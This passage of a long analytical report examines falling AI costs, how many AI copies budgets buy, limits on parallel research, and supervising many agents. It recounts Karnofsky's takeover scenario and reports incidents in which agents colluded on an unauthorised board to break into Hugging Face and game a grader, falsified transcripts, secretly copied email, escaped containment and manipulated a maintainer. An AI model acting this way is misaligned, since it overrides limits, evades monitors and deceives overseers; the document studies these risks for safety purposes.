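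Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech found that costs fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged. They included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. When they included all models, the fall was about half as large. The figure for software repair is the least certain, because it comes from only 19 models.

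In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used economists' price-index methods and found a much slower price decline. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on many benchmarks, and estimated that the average price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026. Other reasonable methods gave declines of 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold a year.

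A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model needs, so Zhu also estimated the price per completed task. The direction of the result depends on the method and the months covered:

- from April 2025, a rise of 36% a year;
- from September 2025, a rise of 120% a year;
- from March 2026, a fall of 38% a year.

All three series end in July 2026, and each is so uncertain that it is compatible with no change. Zhu withdrew an earlier per-task result in November 2026 for this reason. The main problem is that the token counts come from one set of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study, so they are not evidence for or against a 13-fold fall.

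Averaging only partly explains the gap between the 1.7-fold and 13-fold per-token results. The average price of everything on sale naturally falls more slowly than the price of the cheapest sufficiently capable model. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest sufficiently capable model, and its price per token fell only 1.6-fold a year with a moderate capability requirement and 2.3-fold with a higher one.

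The level of performance seems to matter more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving scores in the lowest range on GPQA-Diamond fell only 1.7-fold a year, while the cost for the highest range fell 31-fold. A level that only the newest models can reach is very expensive at first, but competitors and smaller models quickly bring the price down. Once a cheap model can do the task, further savings are small. AGI would start at the expensive end, so its cost might well fall faster than average in its first year.

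The cost of real work may also fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Newer models may have trained on the benchmark questions or on similar material, which would make the score cheaper to reach without making the corresponding work cheaper. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks that anchor the capability scale, and six behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if models had seen the questions. Leaving out these six slowed the fall in one version of the index from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold a year, but barely changed the ranking of the models.

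Customers' choices have the opposite effect. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu found that the price fell about 7-fold a year when every model counted equally and over 20-fold when models were weighted by usage. The sample is small and comes from a single marketplace, and the margins of error are wide, but the result suggests that an unweighted index can miss much of the benefit to customers.

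The reason the cost falls also matters for counting copies. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Dividing the 13-fold yearly fall in customers' costs by 1.49 leaves a factor of 8.7, which must come from better models, better software and thinner profit margins. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose prices should include little profit, and estimated that better algorithms cut the cost about 3-fold a year. Someone with a fixed budget benefits from all of the causes, but a developer with a fixed stock of chips benefits only from better models and software. The developer's number of copies may therefore grow 3- to 9-fold a year even if costs to customers fall 13-fold.

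### What $10 billion a year would buy

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year running AGI. A leading developer could afford this, since Anthropic spent nearly that much on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Suppose also that the first AGI costs $1,000 for each hour of human work it completes. The budget then buys 10 million hours a year, the work of 5,000 full-time employees at 2,000 hours each. The table shows how many people's work the same budget would buy later, and how long the cost would take to fall to $100 an hour, roughly what a company might pay for an expensive professional.

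| Annual fall in cost | Workers at first | After one year | After two years | Time until $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 5,000 | 65,000 | 845,000 | 11 months |
| 5-fold | 5,000 | 25,000 | 125,000 | 17 months |
| 1.7-fold | 5,000 | 8,500 | 14,450 | over 4 years |

The number of AGIs when AGI is first achieved can therefore differ greatly from the number a year later, and a forecast of one can be badly wrong for the other. At first, the budget pays for 5,000 workers, half the roughly 10,000 people that frontier AI companies employ. A year later, at the fastest rate in the table, the same budget pays for more than six times as many workers as those companies employ.

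In the period in between, few organisations can afford many copies, even if they have the weights. At $1,000 an hour, one full-time equivalent costs $2 million a year, so a team of 100 costs $200 million. Governments and the largest companies could pay this for especially valuable work, and AI developers would probably use much of their own supply for research. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, a full-time equivalent costs about $154,000 after one year and $12,000 after two, which a small business could afford. With a 5-fold annual fall, the figures are $400,000 and $80,000.

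The starting cost of $1,000 an hour is an assumption, and the period of scarcity could be much shorter or never happen. If AGI arrived at 3% of a $100 wage, as Redwood Research's estimate for current models would suggest, the same budget would immediately pay for about 1.7 million workers. The starting cost could also be higher, because it depends partly on when someone decides to call the system AGI. If the cost of a fixed level of ability falls 13-fold a year, a developer willing to pay ten times as much per task can reach that level about 11 months earlier. Developers would then be able to afford the fewest copies at the time of the earliest demonstrations. Spending more can't bring the date forward indefinitely, since Ord notes that current methods of inference scaling often reach a point where more computation doesn't help.

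The scarcity would also last longer if developers could not keep training models. Zhu found that the list price of an existing model falls by only about 7% a year, and that nearly all of the improvement comes from new models that offer more capability at a similar price. If a government pause prohibited all new training, including training smaller models to imitate the AGI, the budget might pay for little more than 5,000 workers a year later. The number would probably grow somewhat faster than list prices imply, because providers can improve their serving software without changing what they charge. A collapse in the supply of chips would prolong the scarcity less, because developers could still run better models and software on existing chips. A year of those improvements could raise 5,000 workers to 15,000 at Gundlach and colleagues' rate for algorithms, or to as many as 44,000 if better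 models and software accounted for all of the 13-fold fall not due to hardware.

Growing budgets would shorten the period. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing is rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If a developer's budget for running AGI grew fourfold each year while the cost of the work fell fivefold, its 5,000 workers would become 100,000 after one year and 2 million after two. With a 13-fold annual fall in cost, they would become 260,000 and then 13.5 million, if the developer could find enough chips to rent or buy.

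## What many copies could achieve together

With 13.5 million AI workers, a developer would have over a thousand times the staff of a typical frontier AI company today. Whether it could do a thousand times as much depends on how easily the work can be divided among them, since some jobs consist of steps that have to wait for earlier ones.

### Overpowering humanity

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that human-level AI systems could defeat humanity by numbers alone. He assumes that the systems, for whatever reason, work together to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could succeed. His argument that they could depends on claims about their numbers, speed, resources and coordination.

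Karnofsky's starting population of several hundred million copies is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. This figure assumes a very large training run, and estimates of how many copies a single developer's chips could run are usually far lower. But Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few AIs. Most of the world's chips would then be available to anyone able to rent or hack them, which Carl Shulman compares to dry tinder waiting for a spark. One escaped AI could copy itself onto a few machines, earn money and rent more. The argument therefore requires spare hardware but not a huge initial population.

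Karnofsky expects the population to grow quickly. The AIs could buy more chips with their earnings, and their research could allow each chip to run more copies, so there might soon be billions of copies. One objection is that nobody could put so many copies to work so fast. Someone has to decide what 300 million new workers should do and stop them from duplicating each other's work. A new drug or machine also earns nothing until it has gone through physical design, trials, regulatory approval and sales, and the first developer may have only six months to two years before rivals catch up. AI managers could do much of the organising, and investors might fund a product long before it reaches the market, but growth to billions would still probably take longer than this calculation implies.

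The delay barely weakens the conclusion, because the AIs in this scenario can wait. Karnofsky expects them to behave well while people deploy them for profit throughout the economy, and possibly in weapons.

Before they could fight openly, the AIs would need machines that people can't switch off, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". They might recruit people to rent property and servers, make a company's own servers appear to be doing normal work, or strike a deal with a government. In an arms race, a government might build a secret, well-defended site for its AIs without the AIs having to deceive anyone. Karnofsky adds that a huge population could fit into a small space, and the serving estimates for Kimi K2.6 partly support this. At 35 tokens a second, a million copies with short contexts would need about 85 of Nvidia's racks. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, they would need about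 3,400 racks, which would be much harder to hide.

Karnofsky discusses coordination only in a single footnote, which suggests that the AIs could email each other. Communicating would be easy, but it is much less certain that the AIs would share an aim. Copies of one model have the same weights, so if training gave one of them a hostile aim, the others would probably have it too, and each could predict the others' behaviour fairly well. This reasoning doesn't extend to models from different developers, which have different weights. Karnofsky answers the objection that competing AIs would keep each other in check by saying that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. That answer holds only if AIs built by rivals would side with each other against the people who run them. If half of them kept doing what their operators wanted, the hostile half would face an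 equal number of equally skilled opponents.

The number of copies therefore affects how dangerous a shared hostile aim would be, but it is not evidence that such an aim is likely. Karnofsky left the question of how likely it is to later posts.

### Speeding up AI research

In the argument about research, the developer itself assigns the copies to improving AI, so no hostile aim is required. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on automation at American AI companies, forecasts that each company's effective workforce will grow from single-digit thousands to tens of thousands, then hundreds of thousands.

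These workers could also increase their own number by finding better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more copies to continue the search. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that these efficiency gains are essential for sustained exponential growth in a standard type of economic model, in which ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If AIs become more capable but each copy needs as much compute as before, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, which isn't enough to sustain that growth.

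The feedback loop of AI systems improving AI accelerates only if the added research effort outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) presents empirical evidence that it could. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. In the simulation, growth became explosive and reached a singularity within six years, and bottlenecks did not change this as long as automation advanced fast enough.

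Economists often describe the effect of more researchers with a power law. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the common form:

rate of improvement = N^λ × A^(1−β)

Here N is the number of researchers, A is the current efficiency of the algorithms, and β represents how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 1, a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast, but at λ = 0.5, only ten times as fast. The table shows the speed-up at three illustrative values of λ, with everything else held constant.

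| Increase in copies | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 100-fold | 4 | 10 | 25 |
| 10,000-fold | 16 | 100 | 630 |

If λ is well below 1, errors in the estimated number of copies matter less. Epoch AI's interval for the number of OpenAI's digital workers spans a factor of 750, but at λ = 0.5 the corresponding research output differs by a factor of only 27.

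The speed of each copy then matters more than the number of copies. For example, 100,000 copies that do everything ten times as fast would make about 3.2 times as much progress as a million slower copies at λ = 0.5. This is a point in favour of AI 2027's forecast of fewer, faster copies. But making each copy faster usually reduces the chips' total output, and faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments.

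The value of λ also depends on the task. It is probably close to 1 for much of what Karnofsky's AIs would do, such as earning wages, persuading thousands of people separately or searching many computer systems for weaknesses. It is probably lower for developing a new weapon.

### Limits on working in parallel

The power law has no upper limit, so it implies that enough researchers could achieve any rate of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test several rounds of improvements.

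He therefore adds a quantity called parallelization technology, which means the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let a single project use more agents at once. In his model:

effective research inputs = the smaller of (raw research inputs, inputs that parallelization technology can absorb)

Suppose a company has 10,000 researchers and its tools can coordinate at most 200,000. If it adds copies until it has a million researchers, the power law with λ = 0.5 predicts that progress will be ten times as fast. With the coordination limit, it is only 4.5 times as fast, and 100 million researchers would do no better. The company can raise the limit by developing better tools, but developing them is also research, subject to the same constraints.

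Trammell distinguishes three outcomes once AI has fully automated research:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the limit makes no difference to the conventional forecast.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

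Past growth rates can't show which of these is most likely. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them, so history provides little evidence of where the limit lies.

Sequential work limits what many copies could achieve together in AI research. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening any one experiment takes a technical advance, such as faster chips. Coordination is another limit. A million researchers have to make different plans, since a second discovery of the same algorithm is worth almost nothing, and they have to learn from each other's results and combine them.

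AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with the same weights and context, so they don't need years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

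If many copies estimate the same quantity and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.1, averaging a million of their estimates is only about as accurate as averaging ten independent ones. Similarity would therefore make hostile copies worse at research, even though it would help them coordinate. But Trammell expects that developers could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are far easier to modify than brains.

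Experiments also need chips, so they compete with the copies for computing power. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to final training runs. Suppose progress depends equally on copies and experiments, each with an exponent of 0.5. A company with a fixed stock of chips would then progress fastest by splitting them equally between the two. If it increased the copies' share from 50% to 90%, it would have 80% more copies, but its research would be 40% slower.

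The true relationship could be better or worse than this. Attempts to measure how well researchers can substitute for experiments have been inconclusive. Researchers often see computing power as a constraint. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), computing power came up as a possible limit 11 times and data five times, although some participants saw the shortage of computing power as an engineering problem that more hardware would solve.

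### Evidence from inside AI companies

Anthropic's figure of 26% for the research and development work that Claude led in August 2026 is compatible with a fairly small speed-up. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, to scientific progress. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

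If f is 0.26 and Claude does its share instantly, the company works only 1.35 times as fast. The comparison is rough because 26% of the work may not take 26% of the time, and Claude also helps with much of the rest. Still, Anthropic has already met this kind of limit. Human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, treats the strength of such bottlenecks as a separate quantity to measure in each field, along with the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them.

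METR's investigation at Anthropic suggested a larger effect, roughly a doubling, but its interval of 1.3 to 3 includes 1.35.

Other measures vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about fourfold in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. These figures measure different things, and extra lines of code are the weakest evidence of research progress. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This is good evidence that researchers want to use agents, but spending doesn't measure how much they produce or discover with them.

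Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to estimate whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that AI keeps accelerating it without growth in human labour or training compute. Their condition is:

return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and the relationship between that index and training compute gives about 6.5 for the last term. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

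Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when any productivity gain from AI was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a gain of more than ninefold, and Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. This suggests that progress was not self-sustaining over the period as a whole. But they expect the gain per point to be increasing, so the average over 16 points may understate the gain over the latest few. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the score of Opus 4.8.

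A second calculation depends on how many copies a company runs. Earlier research implies that one point on the index is worth roughly 15–30% more copies. If companies divide their spending efficiently, the gain in research effort from one point is this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. If a point is worth 30% more copies, that share would have to exceed about half for progress to become self-sustaining. If it is worth 15%, even spending the whole budget on copies would fall just short. Cunningham and colleagues had no data on the share and assumed it was still low. The share may be rising fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the portion of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

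Better judgement could speed up research without more copies. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments, and expresses the benefit as a multiple of computing power. That multiple doubles with every 4.6 points on the index, or about 0.15 per point in the units of the condition above. The benefit is scaled by the share of spending that goes to experiments directed by AI. If a fully automated laboratory spent half its budget on such experiments and half on running AI researchers, the two effects together would come to between 0.15 and 0.23, compared with a threshold of 0.154.

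The low end of that range is just below the threshold and the high end is well above it, but both assume that judgement keeps improving at the recent rate. *TasteVal* makes the same assumption when it applies its result to the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress. Applying the result raises the proportion of simulations in which better judgement alone produces a singularity from 51% to 88%.

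Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be narrow or brief. AI may be best at improving algorithms whose results are easy to check, and some of those have little room left to improve. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its performance. Two of the paper's authors, in a note for METR (2026), call their calibration "very loose". They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

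Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. That seems right, but it leaves outsiders dependent on the figures companies choose to publish. When a company repeats the same measurement, its figures are reasonable evidence of a trend, but they are poor evidence of the size of the effect because an engineer who finishes a task with Claude can only guess how long it would have taken without it. Outsiders can also learn almost nothing about λ from these figures, since the number of agents, the quality of the models and the supply of chips have all changed together.

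Experiments could separate these causes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, with AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The results would show how many agents can work on the problem before the extra ones mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

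## Supervising many copies: incidents and arithmetic

More agents also produce more failures for people to deal with. Suppose N agents are running and each has a chance p of doing something seriously wrong on a given day, such as deleting a customer's data or breaking into a computer system. The expected number of failures a day is N × p.

If p is 1 in 10,000, a company with ten agents would go almost three years, on average, between failures. The 30,000 agents that Anthropic counted on its main internal platform in August 2026 would produce three failures a day. Ten million agents would produce 1,000 a day, or one every 86 seconds. Their developer would have to cut p to about 1 in 3.3 million to get back down to three a day.

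Developers would find it hard to show in advance that a system is that reliable. If a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 3.3 million takes about ten million.

### Failures that arrive together

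If each of N copies fails with probability p, the average number of failures is N × p, whether they happen one at a time or all at once. Copies of one model share weights, so an input that makes one copy fail can make the others fail too. A misleading web page or an unsolvable task might reach thousands of copies at about the same time. The copies won't all react identically, because each has its own context and its output is partly random, but their failures will tend to coincide.

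The correlation ρ between two agents' failures measures this tendency. At ρ = 0 the agents fail independently, and at ρ = 1 either all of them fail on a given day or none do. One agent's failure has a variance of p(1 − p). Adding up N of these, plus a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents, gives the variance of the daily total:

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

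The table gives the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which measures how far the daily total strays from its average.

| Correlation ρ | 30,000 agents (average 3 a day) | 10 million agents (average 1,000 a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 32 |
| 0.001 | 9.6 | 3,200 |
| 0.025 | 47 | 15,800 |
| 1 | 300 | 100,000 |

Every row has the same average of 1,000 failures a day. But in the bottom row, ten million agents cause no failures on 9,999 days out of 10,000 and ten million failures on the remaining day. A team large enough to handle 1,000 failures a day would typically have nothing to do for decades, then face 10,000 times as many failures as it was sized for.

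A correlation as small as 0.025 could arise if half of the failures were independent, at 500 a day, and the other half came from a rare input that appears on one day in 1,000 and makes 5% of the copies, or 500,000, fail at once. A developer that watched its agents for a year would have about a 70% chance of never seeing the rare input. In that case, it would record 500 failures a day and conclude that its agents were twice as safe as they are. Running more copies doesn't reduce the variation relative to the average. At ρ = 0.025, the standard deviation is about 16 times the average in both columns.

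Shared weights also make faults easier to fix. A developer that finds a fault in one copy can correct every copy it runs by retraining the model or changing its instructions, whereas a company that corrects one employee's bad habit still has to train everyone else.

Copies also share any correction, and a correction can introduce a new fault. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions hidden in text.

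### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, all supposedly isolated from one another.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack.

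The agents' common trigger was being assigned a hopeless task. According to OpenAI's own technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym's creators believe that some tasks are impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with hopeless tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic grader, and they hoped that data at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked.

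The attack then spread through communication between agents. Among 533 agents METR tracked that were already active on the board, participation rose quickly from about 20% to over 90% once one agent had shown that a break-in was possible. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of all the agents launched. But almost all the agents in contact with one another took part, so a failure rate measured on isolated agents would have poorly predicted what the group did.

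METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run risky experiments for the others. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The agents also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict, so they ran into some of the limits on parallel work that Trammell describes.

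Karnofsky's scenario assumes that copies could coordinate, and this incident is strong evidence that they can, even without planning it in advance. It is much weaker evidence for the hostile aim his scenario also requires. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat on a test and were generally inclined to help their peers. By the end of the period METR studied, they had not found a general way to fool the grader, and the grader did not run the check that worried them most.

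The conditions were also unusual. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had switched off its filters against cyberattacks. In later experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. But going from 30,000 agents to ten million would multiply the number of failures by about 333 if the failure rate per agent stayed the same.

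The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. A shortage of reviewers doesn't fully explain the delay. After an alert on 27 June, staff had already found agents using an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs.

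The computer scientist Stuart Russell counts the incident as a significant loss of control. A United Nations scientific panel, also cited by Hindustan Times, uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI contained the agents after it worked out what they were doing, but for more than a week it did not know it needed to. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last.

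### Ten runs in 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, saw similar behaviour in the same month and published enough data to calculate a rate. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and to manipulate its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The table breaks the runs down by model. The figure of nine runs for Mythos 5 was obtained by subtraction.

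| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall rate is about 800 times the 1 in 10,000 used above, but it applies to difficult hacking tasks with safeguards removed. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means. This resembles the trigger at OpenAI, although some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

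If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the overall rate would be roughly 4% to 15%. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

Anthropic's experience gives a far lower rate. It reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That is one organisation for every 47,000 runs. The two figures are not directly comparable, since AISI counted attempts as well as successes and deliberately gave its agents internet access. But a gap of several thousandfold suggests that p depends heavily on what people ask an agent to do and what it can reach, so a developer can't measure p once and apply it everywhere.

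KTVU also lists break-ins by Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse during cybersecurity tests, so models with different weights have failed in similar ways under similar conditions. A customer that splits its work among several developers' models would probably make failures less correlated, but shouldn't assume the correlation is zero.

### The reviewing burden

If an automatic monitor flagged 1% of ten million agents each day and a person spent ten minutes on each flag, reviewing the 100,000 flags would take about 16,700 hours each day, the work of 2,100 full-time reviewers. To cover weekends as well, the developer would need about 2,900 reviewers, over a quarter of the combined staff of all the frontier AI companies.

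Reviewers would spend nearly all of this effort on false alarms. At p = 1 in 10,000, at most 1,000 of the 100,000 flags are real failures. A reviewer who handles 48 flags a day would see a real one about every two days and would struggle to stay alert in between.

Assuming one flag per agent is also optimistic, because an agent makes many decisions a day. Anthropic's monitor analysed a billion decisions in August 2026. If it had flagged 1% of them, and each flag had taken ten minutes to review, the company would have needed about 6,700 reviewers for only 30,000 agents.

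Developers therefore use AI systems to do most of the reviewing. OpenAI wrote in an August 2026 post that it expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". Automated review can grow with the number of agents, since the same chips can run both agents and reviewers.

METR's own investigation illustrates both the need for automated review and its weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. If each transcript were two million tokens long, one person reading 238 words a minute would need almost 70 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators instead gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, and checked selected passages themselves.

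These agents overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent under review. In one case, a reviewing agent did not make clear that another agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR believes a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

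GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have detected them.

Shared flaws weaken a review even if the reviewer is honest. Suppose 1,000 failures occur in a day and a monitor misses 100 of them. A second, independent monitor that catches 90% of those leaves 10 undetected, while a copy of the first monitor with the same blind spots leaves all 100. Using a different model as the reviewer should help, though models trained in similar ways may still overlook the same things.

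Reviewers also need accurate records. METR found clear evidence that agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, apparently as tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use different records from the ones METR received.

### What developers changed

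Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

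In the longer term, OpenAI plans to monitor the written reasoning and actions of every model that can use tools. The most serious alerts reach staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI built those monitors knowing what had gone wrong.

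The 30-minute rule works only while serious alerts are rare. With 1,000 serious failures a day, about 20 new alerts would arrive every 30 minutes. The developer would have to keep pausing its agents, automate the decision or ignore some of the alerts.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

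This pause lasted 11 days and covered both training and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes new offline environments and a campaign in which the company's strongest models tried to break out of them. More than two months after the Hugging Face incident, the models found ways to escape, reach the internet and communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

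Outsiders have confirmed only part of this progress. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found further vulnerabilities in a trial review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

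AISI now requires a specific justification before it gives agents internet access, and is introducing monitors that can block actions while a test is running. It is also adding checks that the agents can solve each task by the intended route. These checks take little effort and address a trigger that many copies can share. They are harder to apply in training, where OpenAI says the scale makes it difficult to ensure that every problem has a proper solution.

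On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. They are too few to review millions of agents by hand, so they will have to contribute mainly by improving automated safeguards.

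Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new top model to make its successors more capable, according to the German article *Anthropic bremst*. The wait gives staff time to examine the model before large numbers of copies start work on the next one. Neither measure limits how many copies of Anthropic's existing models can run in the meantime.

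## Leaked and open weights: who else could run the copies

A developer can pause only its own copies, not those that other people run from stolen or published weights. Transferring Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights takes just over an hour on a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Someone who obtains a model's leaked weights avoids the cost and months of training. They don't get the developer's chips, serving software or next model. But nobody monitors their copies, and a little further training is often enough to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

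### The thief's population

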